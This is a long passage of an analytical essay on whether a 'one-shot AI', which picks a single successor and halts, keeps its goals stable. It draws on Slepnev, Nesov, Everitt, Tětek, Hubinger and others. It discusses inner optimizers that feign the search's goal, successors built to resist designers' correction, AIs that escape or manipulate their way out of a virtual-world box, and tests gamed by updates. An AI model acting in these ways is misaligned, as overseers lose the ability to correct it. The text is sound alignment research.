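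However, the formula doesn't specify what makes the choice. The environment computes everything the agent does after the first step, so Orseau and Ring attribute the "genuine choice" to whoever sets the starting program, such as its programmers. Nesov's one-shot AI makes that choice in place of the programmers. On that reading, π* corresponds to the successor, and the one-shot AI is the program that finds it.

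The search is harder when the program doing it is part of the world. Orseau and Ring need no special account of "given", because a designer outside the grid can fill the square in different ways and work out what the same rules would do with each. Slepnev's program is part of the grid, so it needs both such an account and a quine. Orseau and Ring say their framework avoids the problem of self-reference because it picks the agent with the highest value, whether or not that agent can reason about itself. The problem returned when Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied self-modifying agents that treat their own future versions as part of the environment. According to *New paper*, a 2014 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one naive approach let such an agent put off an important task forever.

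Another difference is that Slepnev's model protects the program until it halts, however long that takes, whereas Orseau and Ring don't guarantee this. If the first program itself occupied the square, a search through 10³⁰¹ possible outputs would get a very low score, because a glider could destroy the heart long before the search ended.

Orseau and Ring also point out that the best starting program need not contain the utility function in any form. The function ranks the candidate programs, but the top-ranked program might bring about good results without representing them as a goal. Omohundro's agent keeps its goal by protecting its utility function. A one-shot AI's successor might have no utility function to protect, and the first program's goal would then survive only in the successor's behavior.

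## The argument that one decision keeps goals stable

Slepnev thought that a one-shot AI takes care of goal stability almost automatically, but he never listed the assumptions behind this. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The first program's calculation runs undisturbed, and it affects the world only through its output.
2. The program's prior fits the world.
3. The search for an output serves the utility function, and not some other goal-directed process that arises inside the search.
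4. The utility function is the one the designer intended.

The conclusion is that everything after the decision, including any successor and anything the successor builds, happens because the first program chose it for its high score on the original utility function.

Premises 1 and 3 ensure that the choice reflects the utility function. Premise 2 makes the program's scores a good guide to what will happen, and premise 4 ensures that the designer wants the result. If the program can't finish the whole search, the argument also needs the premise that a nearly best successor is good enough.

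Suppose the first program can build either a fixed machine that does one simple job or a successor that can learn. With invented numbers, the fixed machine is worth 60 for certain. The successor is worth 90 if it works and nothing if it fails, and the program's prior probability that it will work is 0.9.

| Output | Expected utility according to the prior | Expected utility if the true probability is 0.5 |
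|---|---|---|
| Fixed machine | 60 | 60 |
| Successor | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 |

The program launches the successor. If the true probability is 0.5, this loses 15 on average, although the program calculated correctly and its goal never changed. The prior doesn't have to be exact, since the successor is the better choice whenever the true probability is above two thirds.

Now suppose that "failure" means the successor's goal drifts and it starts pursuing something else. The first program includes this possibility in its calculation, scores it 0, and launches the successor anyway because 81 is more than 60. So the goal may not survive even if all four premises hold. The argument shows only that the first program used its own goal to weigh the risk of losing that goal.

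### Whether the calculation runs undisturbed

As Nesov objected, Slepnev had built premise 1 into his model. In the discussion under *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, he described the alternative. If something can tamper with the program while it runs, the program is mistaken about its own nature, because its decision won't have the effect it expects. For example, the program might prove that returning 5 will empty the universe, and return 5, just as a stray glider hits the register and changes the 5 to a 7. The proof is valid, but it relied on the coupling axiom, which was false.

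Slepnev told another commenter that the program would take possible interference into account. It can do this for interference that comes after the calculation, because the prior can include worlds in which the register sometimes misfires, and the program can look for a value that does well even then. But if the glider hits the memory that holds the utility function, the program will search efficiently for the wrong thing, and nothing in the altered program will correct for the change.

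Nesov added that the program is vulnerable for as long as it runs, not only while it loads. If the chance of a disturbance is 1 in 10,000 each hour, a 1,000-hour search has about a 10% chance of at least one disturbance, and a 10,000-hour search has a 63% chance.

The second half of premise 1 rules out side channels, the ways a running computation affects the world other than through its intended output. A real computer draws power, gives off heat and radio noise, and takes a certain amount of time to finish. The one-shot formula compares outputs, and most of these effects will be the same whichever output is chosen, so they don't bias the choice. They become dangerous if some part of the search can vary them to pursue a goal of its own, which premise 3 is supposed to exclude.

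Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent inside its world has well-defined input and output channels, partly because a large world may contain copies of the agent. Suppose a second, identical computer sits elsewhere on Slepnev's grid, and the goal is to move a pattern 100 cells to the right. Both computers return the same value and their actuators build identical devices, so the pattern may end up 200 cells away. A program with a complete description of the grid could account for the copy, but a designer who treats one register as the only point of contact with the world would miss it.

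Armstrong later suggested that such assumptions could be exactly true inside a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. He argued that sealed boxes and clean boundaries are simplifications, and that any model of real physics will be wrong or incomplete somewhere. But a virtual machine is itself a model, and its rules hold exactly inside it. An AI running in one can have a complete and correct description of its whole world, including itself.

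The physical computer underneath can still go wrong, so Armstrong has the AI consider two hypotheses. Under H1, its model of the virtual world is entirely correct. Under H2, bits in the virtual world sometimes flip at random, which can happen only if the real world is interfering. The AI also has a button that ends the run, and it maximises

u* = r^T · [(u given H1) + (2 given H2)].

- u is a utility between 0 and 1 for what happens in the virtual world.
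- T is the step at which the AI presses the button.
- r is a discount factor just below 1, so waiting costs something.

Under H2, stopping is worth 2, which is more than u can be. Suppose that r is 0.99, the two terms are weighted by their probabilities, and u is now 0.9 and would reach 1 after ten more steps. If the AI thinks interference is 1% likely, stopping is worth 0.911 and carrying on is worth 0.913, so it carries on. At 5%, stopping is worth 0.955 and carrying on 0.950, so it presses the button. The AI is much less cautious early in its work: if u is 0 and ten more steps would raise it to 0.5, it will continue until it thinks interference is about 70% likely. Armstrong expected that someone could improve the formula.

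Some people on LessWrong doubted that an AI with a goal in a virtual world would confine itself to that world. One imagined an AI that wants only to win an online shooting game, and so looks up the other players' real identities and upsets them through the game's chat. Another thought an AI that wanted virtual paperclips might turn the universe into a computer and copy them straight into memory. A defender of the idea replied by proposing to treat the AI and its toy world as an abstract mathematical process that people merely watch. Tricking the watchers into supplying more computing power would change what happens on their machine but add nothing to the abstract process, so the AI would discard the plan as a waste of effort. Slepnev had similarly told Dmytry that rewriting an equation does not solve the original one.

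This defence helps an AI whose utility function covers only the virtual world. A one-shot AI's utility function covers the real history that follows its output, so a virtual machine can give it an exact model of its own calculation but not of anything its actuators affect. The designer still has to keep the hardware running correctly.

Giving the program a goal of protecting its own run would be a mistake, as Armstrong found with an earlier version of his idea. He imagined an AI that seeks the best action "machine A" could compute, and knows that it would stop being machine A if anything modified it. He hoped that it would therefore leave itself alone. But it would also have a motive to stop anyone else from modifying it, and might set up an isolated part of itself that manipulates the real world to prevent this. The one-shot formula creates no such motive, because it only compares outputs.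 Protection has to come from outside the program, and Leake's QACI plan includes a proposal for boxing the first program.

### Whether the prior fits the world

Slepnev accepted that his program will do what its designer tells it only if its prior describes the real world well. He thought known physics was the easy case. If the first program has a perfect description of the laws of nature and checks a proof that its successor will behave well, the proof will still hold after a trillion steps. But he worried that unknown physics could turn out to be "malicious in exactly the right way to screw up everything".

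Nesov answered that uncertainty rarely prevents anyone from making the best decision. The program can treat uncertainty as precisely as any other part of the problem. He was more concerned about induction, the step from what an agent has observed to what it expects. An agent always interprets its observations with a method of reasoning it already has. If the AI's method differs from ours, it will draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and further evidence won't necessarily lead it to agree with us. He argued that observations can't change an AI's idea of reality, just as moral arguments can't change its values.

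Suppose two programs observe a coin land heads 20 times in a row. The first started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and now assigns a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, to heads on the next flip. The second started with a probability of 0 that the coin was biased, and still assigns 50%. Even a million heads would not change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a biased coin by a factor that depends on the evidence, and the result is still 0 when the prior is 0.

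A very small prior probability is different, at least for an agent that can learn. If the true laws of physics start at one in a million and each observation doubles the odds in their favour, 20 observations bring them to about even. A one-shot AI makes no observations, so only its successor can learn this way, and the AI decides how well to equip the successor before any evidence arrives. If preparing the successor for those laws would lower utility by 1 unit but prevent a loss of 90 units if the laws hold, the expected benefit is only 0.00009 units, so the AI will leave the preparation out. A successor that learns well in general may cover the case with no extra loss of utility, but the AI will choose one only if it also does well in the worlds that are likely under the prior.

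According to Demski and Garrabrant, any agent that is part of its world is smaller than that world, so it can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. The truth is then missing from the agent's list of possibilities, which invalidates many standard guarantees about learning. Slepnev's examples avoid the problem because his grid is almost empty, so you can describe the whole universe by describing the computer, giving a few rules and stating that every other cell is off.

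How much a small error costs depends on how far ahead the goal extends. Tětek and colleagues studied an agent that always picks the best action according to its beliefs, but whose probabilities for each next observation may be off by up to ε. With a discount factor of γ, it can lose at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the formula gives a worst-case loss of about 1.7 out of a possible 10. If γ is 0.99, so that the distant future counts for much more, it gives 99.5 out of a possible 100. The true worst case may be only half as bad, since the formula has been shown to be accurate to within a factor of 2. The loss grows because a 1% error at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one wrong turn in a hundred steps. A one-shot AI's utility function covers everything that follows, so a prior that is slightly wrong at every step could lead to a very large loss.

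Nesov was right that the program can still make the best decision available to it. But Slepnev wanted to know that the decision would also turn out well, and that depends on whether the designer chose a good prior.

### Whether the search serves the utility function

An exhaustive search can't pursue a rival goal, because it only calculates the score of each possible output and keeps the best. No real computer could do this for 10³⁰¹ outputs, and one commenter complained that Slepnev had left finding the plan and its proof "as an exercise for the computer". To find them faster or with less hardware, the program would need a smarter method, such as using one component to propose promising plans and another to check them.

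The same commenter warned that the result could be a paperclipper inside the program, "somehow forced to pursue your given utility function". He thought this looked a lot like sandboxing, which means running untrusted software where it can do only what its owner permits. Suppose the checker accepts the first plan that comes with a proof of a score of at least 80. If the paperclipper finds one plan that scores 81 and another that scores 80 but also produces a great many paperclips, it will propose the second. If the utility function and the prior are both right, the loss is 1 unit. If either is slightly wrong, the paperclipper will favour the passing plans in which the error allows more paperclips.

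The paperclipper can arise without anyone intending it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find something that does its own optimising. Such a process has an incentive to appear to share the search's goal. They also describe an agent that deliberately creates a sub-agent to handle the subgoal of making money. The sub-agent may suggest plans that appear only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.

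*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines how this could happen in machine learning. It calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, and the network it finds may itself be an optimizer. The programmers write the base objective, which is used to select the network. If that network is an optimizer, it also has its own objective, called the mesa-objective, which nobody wrote. Training may favour the mesa-objective only because it led to good scores on the training examples.

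Their example is an agent that learns to find the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and both objectives produce the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned to go to red things will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

The one-shot formula would separate these agents if the program could compute it. Suppose the prior gives a 20% chance that the doors will be blue, and reaching a door is worth 1. As a successor, the agent that goes to doors scores 1 and the one that goes to red things scores 0.8, so the program picks the first. The formula can tell them apart because it scores candidates by everything they would do in the future, while training scores them only by what they have done so far. But a program that relies on tests or a trained component to shorten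 its search could fail to tell them apart, just as training can.

Hubinger and colleagues also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They don't expect this analogy to survive close scrutiny, and they say that the conditions under which training produces an optimizer are very poorly understood. Their work therefore shows one way premise 3 could fail, but not how likely that is.

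A search can also go wrong with no rival inside it. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. The agent would take the $5 if it could prove the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because its premise would be false. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, and with enough time to search it takes the $5. Slepnev's agent would avoid this mistake, because it would also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, and it acts on the highest payoff it has proved. So a small change in how the program searches can determine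 whether it serves its utility function.

### Whether the utility function is the intended one

At the end of his post, Slepnev wrote that putting human values into a form a machine can use looked even harder than keeping a goal stable. A stable goal preserves any mistake the designer made in writing it. Everitt and colleagues wrote that safety against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad".

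Small errors spread evenly over all situations do little harm. Tětek and colleagues show that if a utility function that ranges from 0 to 1 is never off by more than ε in any situation, an agent that optimises it perfectly loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses at most 2 units out of a possible 100.

Leaving something out of the utility function altogether can be much worse. Armstrong imagined asking an AI to cure the flu. It designs a virus that makes everyone almost immune to flu. The virus passes its tests but kills everyone a few years later, which also eliminates the flu. A human engineer follows many unstated constraints, but a program follows only those in its utility function. Nesov gave a stranger example in arguing that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. An AI whose only goal was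 to keep its friendliness provable might fill the universe with machinery for working on that problem and kill everyone before it made a friendly decision.

Designers who notice a mistake in a long-running agent's utility function can try to correct it, though Everitt and colleagues expect the agent to resist, because it judges the correction by the mistaken function. A one-shot AI halts before anyone sees the results of its decision, so the designers can correct only its successor. The first program could in principle build a successor that accepts correction, but one that doesn't will usually score higher on a mistaken utility function. Suppose the designers have an 80% chance of noticing the mistake. On the mistaken function, a successor that they can redirect scores 100 if they don't notice and 10 if they do, which averages 28. If making the successor impossible to redirect takes 5 off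 the score of 100, that successor scores 95 whether or not they notice.

The program would choose differently if the utility function gave enough value to accepting correction. Demski and Garrabrant call this corrigibility and list it among the open problems of building a successor. Another approach is to let the AI learn what people want. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that scores the future by its present utility function has an incentive to stop learning if learning changes that function. A designer could avoid this with a fixed function that refers to whatever people want, so that learning about people helps the agent achieve its goal. The designer would then have to define "whatever people want" correctly before the program runs, with no chance to revise it afterwards.

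### Two senses of stability

A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a case in which an agent best achieves its original goal by giving it up. Agent A wants to fill the universe with copies of a still life. Agent B can certainly destroy A, and will do so unless A changes its goal to filling only the upper half. Both agents know the full state of the world. On the grid that has room for 100 million blocks, A will make none if it keeps its goal and about 50 million if it adopts the weaker one.

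The commenter meant this as an objection but withdrew it after noticing that a goal can be stable in two senses. In the first, the agent's original goal determines everything that happens later, including any change of goal. In the second, whatever is acting later still pursues the original goal. A's goal is stable only in the first sense. The altered agent serves A's original goal as well as possible, but someone who examined it without knowing its history couldn't work out what that goal was. Slepnev agreed.

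The argument from one decision establishes stability only in the first sense. This is a drawback even when the first program chooses correctly. A might like to build an agent that waits for B to disappear and then fills the lower half as well, but B would see this in the agent's code and destroy it, so the agent must genuinely have the weaker goal. If B breaks down a thousand steps later, the altered agent will still leave the lower half empty, although nothing now prevents the agent from filling it.

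The second sense matters more when the prior is wrong. A successor that still pursues the original goal can notice that events are going badly by that goal and try something else. If the first program gave it a simpler goal that seemed sufficient, the successor may have no reason to change course when pursuing the simpler goal no longer serves the original one.

### Comparison with an ideal agent that keeps running

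Everitt and colleagues' results on self-modification make it hard to argue that limiting an ideal agent to a single decision does much to keep its goals stable. In their model, the initial policy chooses only the action that installs the next policy. An ideal agent that keeps running therefore begins with the same choice as a one-shot AI, with the second policy as its successor.

Their proof that this agent keeps its goal works one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal under the original utility function, and a possible replacement would act worse after at least one possible observation. Every observation has a probability above 0, so the replacement has a lower expected utility, and the current policy won't install it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and so is every policy after it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later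 policy may behave badly in a situation that could arise only from an action the agent would never choose. In a real machine, a hardware fault might cause such an action, so the ideal agent also depends on something like premise 1.

A single decision gives the designer fewer ways to go wrong. The one-shot formula contains only one utility function, so the program can't score the future by a later one, as Everitt and colleagues' "hedonistic" agent does. Their "ignorant" agent doesn't account for how its later behaviour will change. A one-shot AI's designer, however, knows that the program will halt and has to include whatever acts next in the world that the program predicts, though the prediction may be poor.

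The one-shot AI also avoids the dispute over whether rational agents must keep their goals, because the first program never reaches a later moment when it could abandon its own. Southan and colleagues deny that rational agents must do so in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, while Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that instrumental rationality does create a bias towards preserving desires, even if the desires are selected at random. The first program's successor may well reach a moment when it could abandon its goal, and the first program has to predict what the successor will do then.

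If the agent is less than ideal, discounting can cancel these advantages. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues found, one slightly bad choice at the very start is enough to make an agent eventually lose everything. A one-shot AI that discounted the future in the same way could choose an equally bad successor. If the agent instead gave every step of a long but finite future its full weight, a choice within 0.01 of the best would lose at most 0.01 in total, whether the agent then halted or kept running. That protection requires the first program to find a successor whose results over that whole future are within 0.01 of the best possible.

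## The objection that the difficulty passes to the successor

Nesov stated the one-shot design in its most general form and raised the main objection to it in the same comment, posted under *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*. He wrote that the first program has to build a successor that is "optimized enough", and that the designer must make sure it can. A designer who knew that the first program was strong enough would have nothing more to do, but Nesov thought designers generally don't know this. A slightly flawed successor may do something "a little bit stupid" when it builds the next program, which may do the same, until by the trillionth step the world is dead.

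Nesov advised having a detailed idea of what the first program could do, so that the designer could see whether it was heading in the right direction. He called this the problem of stable goal systems. He thought Slepnev had therefore left that problem unsolved, and that Slepnev's computer in the Game of Life came with no guarantees.

Slepnev agreed completely and said he didn't yet know how to approach the harder problem. His proof checker would resolve it only in a world where the first program has a perfect model of the physics. There, one proof covers every step, so small faults can't build up from one step to the next.

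Nesov replied that even this would not be safe, and gave his example of the AI that fills the universe with machinery for keeping its friendliness provable. A designer could cause this by asking for a proof that the successor will never act on the world's people until it has proved the action good. The successor would meet this requirement even if it kept building more computers to look for such proofs and never found one.

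The one-shot formula would rank this successor very low, because it leads to a future in which nothing of value happens. The danger arises when the first program can't calculate expected utility and proves some narrower property instead. Any program people could actually run would probably have to do this.

Yudkowsky sided with Nesov when Slepnev suggested the design to him in another discussion. He said Slepnev was sweeping "under the carpet" an issue he admitted he didn't understand, and trusting the AI to deal with it. Yudkowsky objected that Slepnev had not described an algorithm he knew would handle the issue, or explained why it would. In principle Slepnev did have one, since an exhaustive search would rank every possible successor correctly if the premises about the prior and the utility function held. But no computer could finish that search, and Slepnev had not described a faster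 method and explained why it would work, so Yudkowsky's criticism seems fair for any program that could be built.

Slepnev's examples don't help much here either. He told a commenter he wanted to show that stable goal systems aren't difficult to build, and that you can see at a glance whether a given system is stable. But Nesov was worried about successors that reason, and the successors in these examples don't. A device that tells a block from a beehive and fires the right volley has no goal that could drift, and it never has to design a replacement for itself.

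### How small faults add up

If every step has the same probability r of a fatal fault, the chance of getting through n steps without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a fault rate of 10⁻¹², the chance of getting through a trillion steps is about 37%. After three trillion steps it falls to 5%. Making each step ten times more reliable raises the chance of surviving the first trillion steps to 90%, but the chance still approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

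The outcome is different if later programs are more reliable than earlier ones. Suppose the fault rate is 0.005 at the first step and halves at every step after that. The chance of at least one fault can't exceed the sum of the rates, which is never more than 0.01, so the chance of no fault stays at 99% or higher however many steps there are. But the rates have to fall fast enough. If the rate at step i is 0.005/i, the sum grows without limit, although very slowly.

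| Fault rate at step i | Chance of no fault in 10¹² steps | Chance of no fault ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² at every step | 37% | 0 |
| 0.005/i | 87% | 0 |
| 0.01/2^i | 99% | 99% |

Halving assumes that each program is half as likely as the one before to make a fatal mistake, however long the chain gets. By step 34 the fault rate has to be below one in a trillion, and by step 100 below 10⁻³². This must be the rate for the program that actually exists at that step, given everything that led to it, because earlier choices may have favoured an unusually bad program even if the rate for programs in general is low. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, includes this condition in a theorem about how often a chain of updates will select a false improvement. The theorem requires the limit on error at each round to hold whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

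Such reliability is more realistic than it sounds if the only risk at each step is a mistaken check. Suppose a check gives the right answer at least two times in three. Lu shows that if you run it N times independently and take the majority verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−N/18). Keeping that chance below 0.005 at the first step takes 97 runs. The allowed error halves at each later step, which adds only 12 or 13 runs each time, so step 100 takes 1,331.

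But the runs have to be independent. If a checker has a blind spot, it will make the same mistake on the thousandth run as on the first. Lu warns that repeated calls to one AI judge may be correlated in this way, and that agreement between them doesn't show the judge is right. A line of successors could have the same problem if each program inherited its method of checking from the one before.

There is some evidence that faults can build up in present-day AI. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes aligned models that became increasingly misaligned over successive rounds of self-distillation, or training on their own output. The process started from safe outputs, and the first model had not appeared unsafe. These models didn't choose their successors by expected utility, so the experiments don't test the one-shot design. But they suggest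 that someone who inspects the first program in a chain and finds nothing wrong may still be surprised by a later one.

### Which imperfections grow

Nesov does not specify what kind of mistake the programs make over the trillion steps. Tětek and colleagues compared imperfect choice with three other kinds of mistake: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs and the wrong discount factor. For each kind, they worked out the most the agent could lose from a given step onwards.

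The table uses an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, so the most the agent can collect is 10. In the last row, the agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99, and the most it can collect is 100.

| Imperfection | Worst loss from step 1 | Worst loss from step 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 short of the best | 0.01 | 10 |
| Utility function off by up to 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
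| Probabilities off by up to 0.01 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 (out of 100) | 87 (out of 100) |

Only imperfect choice gets worse with time, but a constant loss can still be very large, as the impatient agent in the last row shows. Suppose it can have either 1 unit of utility at each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for seven steps and 1 unit at every step after that. With its own discount factor, it values these options at 5.2 and 4.8, so it chooses the first. With the correct factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

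Tětek and colleagues use a very simple world to show how the error in an agent's choices can grow. One action always earns 1, another always earns 0, and each policy in a series installs the next. With the numbers in the table, the first 66 policies take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action. Seen from the first step, the later loss is worth just under 0.01, so the agent can start on this path without exceeding its permitted error.

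An agent that had the same permitted error but couldn't rewrite itself would still be choosing within 0.01 of the best at step 67. The self-modifying agent had to meet that standard when it made its first choice, but its later policies did not have to. Tětek and colleagues also prove that whenever the policy in force meets the standard, the agent has lost at most 0.01 by modifying itself.

This helps make "optimized enough" more precise. If the first program discounts the future, it should require both that the successor's total score, as calculated today, is within 0.01 of the best, and that the successor and anything it builds will still make choices within 0.01 of the best whenever they act. The second requirement is much harder to establish because it covers every later moment.

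The worst case also differs from Nesov's story, in which each program adds a little stupidity of its own. In the example with the 66 good policies, a single tolerable choice at the start is enough to cause the whole disaster, even if no later program makes an unexpected mistake. Tětek and colleagues doubt that taking its own imperfection into account would necessarily protect an agent, since its reasoning about that imperfection would be subject to the same error.

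It is unclear how likely any of this is. Tětek and colleagues also considered random errors in beliefs and utility functions, and found expected losses within a constant factor of the worst case. For instance, an agent whose utility function is randomly off by 0.01 can still expect to lose 0.05 in some worlds, a quarter of the figure in the table. They give no similar result for imperfect choice, so their work doesn't show whether the growth would appear in an agent whose mistakes were random.

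### Whether every agent acts only once

Nesov's objection places the one-shot AI at the start of a chain of programs. Oliver Sourbut's *You Only Get One Shot* treats everything we usually call an agent as a chain of similar "actor-moments", each of which helps to bring about the next. An actor-moment gets one action and then becomes part of the history of the world.

On this view, an agent that updates its state modifies itself slightly, and self-modification is one way to build a successor. When the chess program lost a game and raised its probability of facing a strong player from 30% to 79%, it built a successor that differed from it by one number. The successor would have differed more if the program had rewritten the procedure that chooses its moves. If the program had instead launched a separate program and halted, the two might have shared no code.

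This makes a one-shot AI much less distinctive than it seemed. An ordinary agent also makes one decision at a time, and everything after that depends on what it leaves behind. The successor a one-shot AI launches is a further series of actor-moments, each of which could go wrong. By Sourbut's definitions, Slepnev's program performs the most extreme form of self-modification, though Slepnev could say that it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem leads to a similar conclusion for ideal agents, since one that keeps running begins with the same choice of successor as one that halts.

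Some practical differences remain. A designer can seal off the first program, let it run for as long as it needs, and study a single calculation that receives no input. No later actor-moment will have such good conditions. But a one-shot AI has to create a whole successor at once. When an ordinary agent updates its state, nearly all of its program stays the same, so a program that was sound before the update is probably sound after it. Once the one-shot AI's successor is running, it also has to go through all of these small updates.

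*You Only Get One Shot* warns that its idea is an aid to intuition and doesn't tell the whole story. Sourbut leaves open what counts as an action or an actor, and how long a moment lasts. The length of a moment greatly affects how quickly the risk of a fault compounds. If every processor cycle is a step, a computer running at a billion cycles per second completes a trillion steps in 17 minutes, and a fault rate of 10⁻¹² per step is far too high. If only the design of a new program counts as a step, there may never be a trillion steps, and the same rate is excellent. Anyone who relies on Nesov's trillion steps therefore has to say what a step is.

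A commenter first thought that Sourbut's picture was more about myopia than about agents that are part of their world, but then doubted this because a system can act once and still aim at the distant future. Sourbut answered that a myopic actor-moment would at least have to be indifferent to whether similar ones came after it. A one-shot AI is far from indifferent to this, since its utility function covers everything its successors do.

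### A successor that corrects its own errors

Leake defended the one-shot design against a critic who argued that an AI acting in the world must constantly detect and correct its own unwanted effects, and could never keep up. Leake replied that this doesn't apply to the first program, AI₀, which has no loop of action and observation. Before it acts, AI₀ can design a successor, AI₁, that will keep itself aligned, with enough error correction that AI₁'s copies would be corrupted approximately zero times before the heat death of the universe. Leake conceded that AI₀ couldn't foresee everything, but argued that it would steer the future much better than people can.

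Error correction works extremely well against random damage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI₁ is a billion bits long and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each second. With a single copy of each bit, AI₁ would have about a thousand wrong bits after one second. Now suppose it keeps nine copies of each bit, compares them every second and restores the majority value. It loses a bit only if five or more of the copies flip in the same second, and the probability of that is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸. In a trillion seconds (about 32,000 years), the chance of losing even one of the billion bits is roughly one in eight million.

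The repair routine preserves whatever AI₀ wrote, including its mistakes. If AI₀ gave AI₁ a slightly bad rule for designing new programs, all nine copies contain that rule. The routine can detect a flipped bit because the other copies differ from the damaged one, but it has no correct copy to compare with a poor decision about how to design something new.

The critic made a related point about the layers of a computer system. Extra copies can repair flipped bits, checksums can reveal garbled messages, and virus scanners can find known hostile programs. None of these would reveal that an attacker had trained a neural network to misbehave when it receives a particular input. Each new layer brings new kinds of error and makes it less obvious what counts as an error. The critic concluded that Leake was treating error correction as if it worked at every layer.

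Leake's proposal has another advantage, which doesn't depend on error-correcting codes detecting bad judgment. If AI₁ is good enough to be left alone, it can run for a trillion steps without redesigning itself a trillion times. If it redesigns itself only ten times, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal fault each time, the chance of no fatal fault is about 99%. AI₁ will learn and make decisions between redesigns, and those decisions may be bad, but they needn't change how it makes later ones.

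Most of the remaining risk is then in the original design of AI₁, so it matters even more whether AI₀ is strong enough. Leake assumes that above some level of alignment and intelligence an AI will recognise undesirable outcomes and be able to prevent them, even by shutting itself down, and that people can build such an AI before they cause irreversible damage. The critic answered that the burden of proof was on Leake. That seems right, because error correction only gives a reason to think AI₁ would stay as AI₀ made it, and Leake still has to show that AI₀ would make it well.

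### Checking a solver that is better than its designers

People often make progress by handing a problem to someone better at solving it, even if they couldn't solve it themselves. Nesov accepted this when he said that a designer who knew the AI was strong enough would be done. The same applies to Yudkowsky's carpet, since it is reasonable to leave an issue to the AI if there is good evidence that the AI can handle it.

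Sometimes the answer provides that evidence. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 10,403 may take a while, but anyone given 101 and 103 can check them by multiplying, without knowing how the solver found them. A successor is harder to check because its worth depends on everything it will do, possibly forever.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a "gate", a program that examines a current program and a proposed replacement and always stops with a verdict of accept or reject. A gate is reliable if it never accepts a replacement that isn't an improvement, and non-conservative if it never rejects one that is. The paper proves that no gate can be both for all possible programs.

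The proof is by contradiction. If such a gate existed, it would be possible to construct a replacement that defeats it. The current program scores 0. The replacement can refer to its own code, as a quine does, so it runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement produces an output that scores 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no improvement. If the gate rejects it, the replacement produces an output that scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. A gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could work through all its possible random choices and calculate which verdict was more likely.

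A one-shot AI needs to recognise only one good successor, not all of them. Moser and colleagues considered this easier task too, and proved that no program can reliably return an improvement from every source of proposals that contains one. The source can include a proposal whose behaviour depends on what the searching program returns. In a one-shot AI, the paperclipper that a commenter imagined inside Slepnev's program would have a motive to write such proposals.

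The first program can still be perfectly reliable if its designer lets it miss good successors. A test that rejects every successor never accepts a bad one, but it is useless. A less strict test could accept only programs simple enough to verify, but a successor that passes may not be "optimized enough". The theorem rules out a general guarantee of finding a good successor, but it doesn't show that a careful search would fail in any particular case.

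The alternative is to limit the test to a fixed list of proposals and a score that counts only what each one does in a set number of steps. The first program can then run them all and compare them. Moser and colleagues show that this method is fully reliable for the limited score and never misses an improvement on the list. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every update raises the limited score and lowers the true score.

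An invented example shows how this might happen. A program scores 1 point on each of a job's 10,000 steps, but the gate that approves its updates checks only the first 1,000. Each update adds 10 points to the score on the checked steps and takes 100 from the score on the rest. After 20 accepted updates, the checked score has risen from 1,000 to 1,200, but the total has fallen from 10,000 to 8,200. A first program that used such a test to choose its successor could make the same mistake in its only decision, and if the successor inherited the test, it could repeat the mistake with every redesign.

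Lu accepts test scores as good evidence only with fresh evaluations of each proposed successor and a separately justified allowance for the difference between the tests and actual use. That allowance would be very hard to justify for a successor that will shape the whole future, because nobody has seen anything comparable in use. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that standards of behaviour must be testable independently of whatever is being revised, since a constraint verified for one version may fail in the next.

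A one-shot AI starts with such a standard, because its utility function stays the same throughout the search and no candidate can revise it. Once the program halts, however, nothing applies that standard to later redesigns unless the successor does so itself. The first program would have to establish in advance that the successor will do this, and no limited test can settle a claim about all the successor's future behaviour. The remaining option is the proof checker that Slepnev suggested, but Löb's theorem limits what a program can prove about a reasoner at least as strong as itself.

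## What the first program must prove about its successor

A designer who relies on a proof checker would let the first program launch a successor only after the program proves that the successor will behave well. But the first program has to find this proof without knowing what the successor will do, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the most natural way of finding it.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

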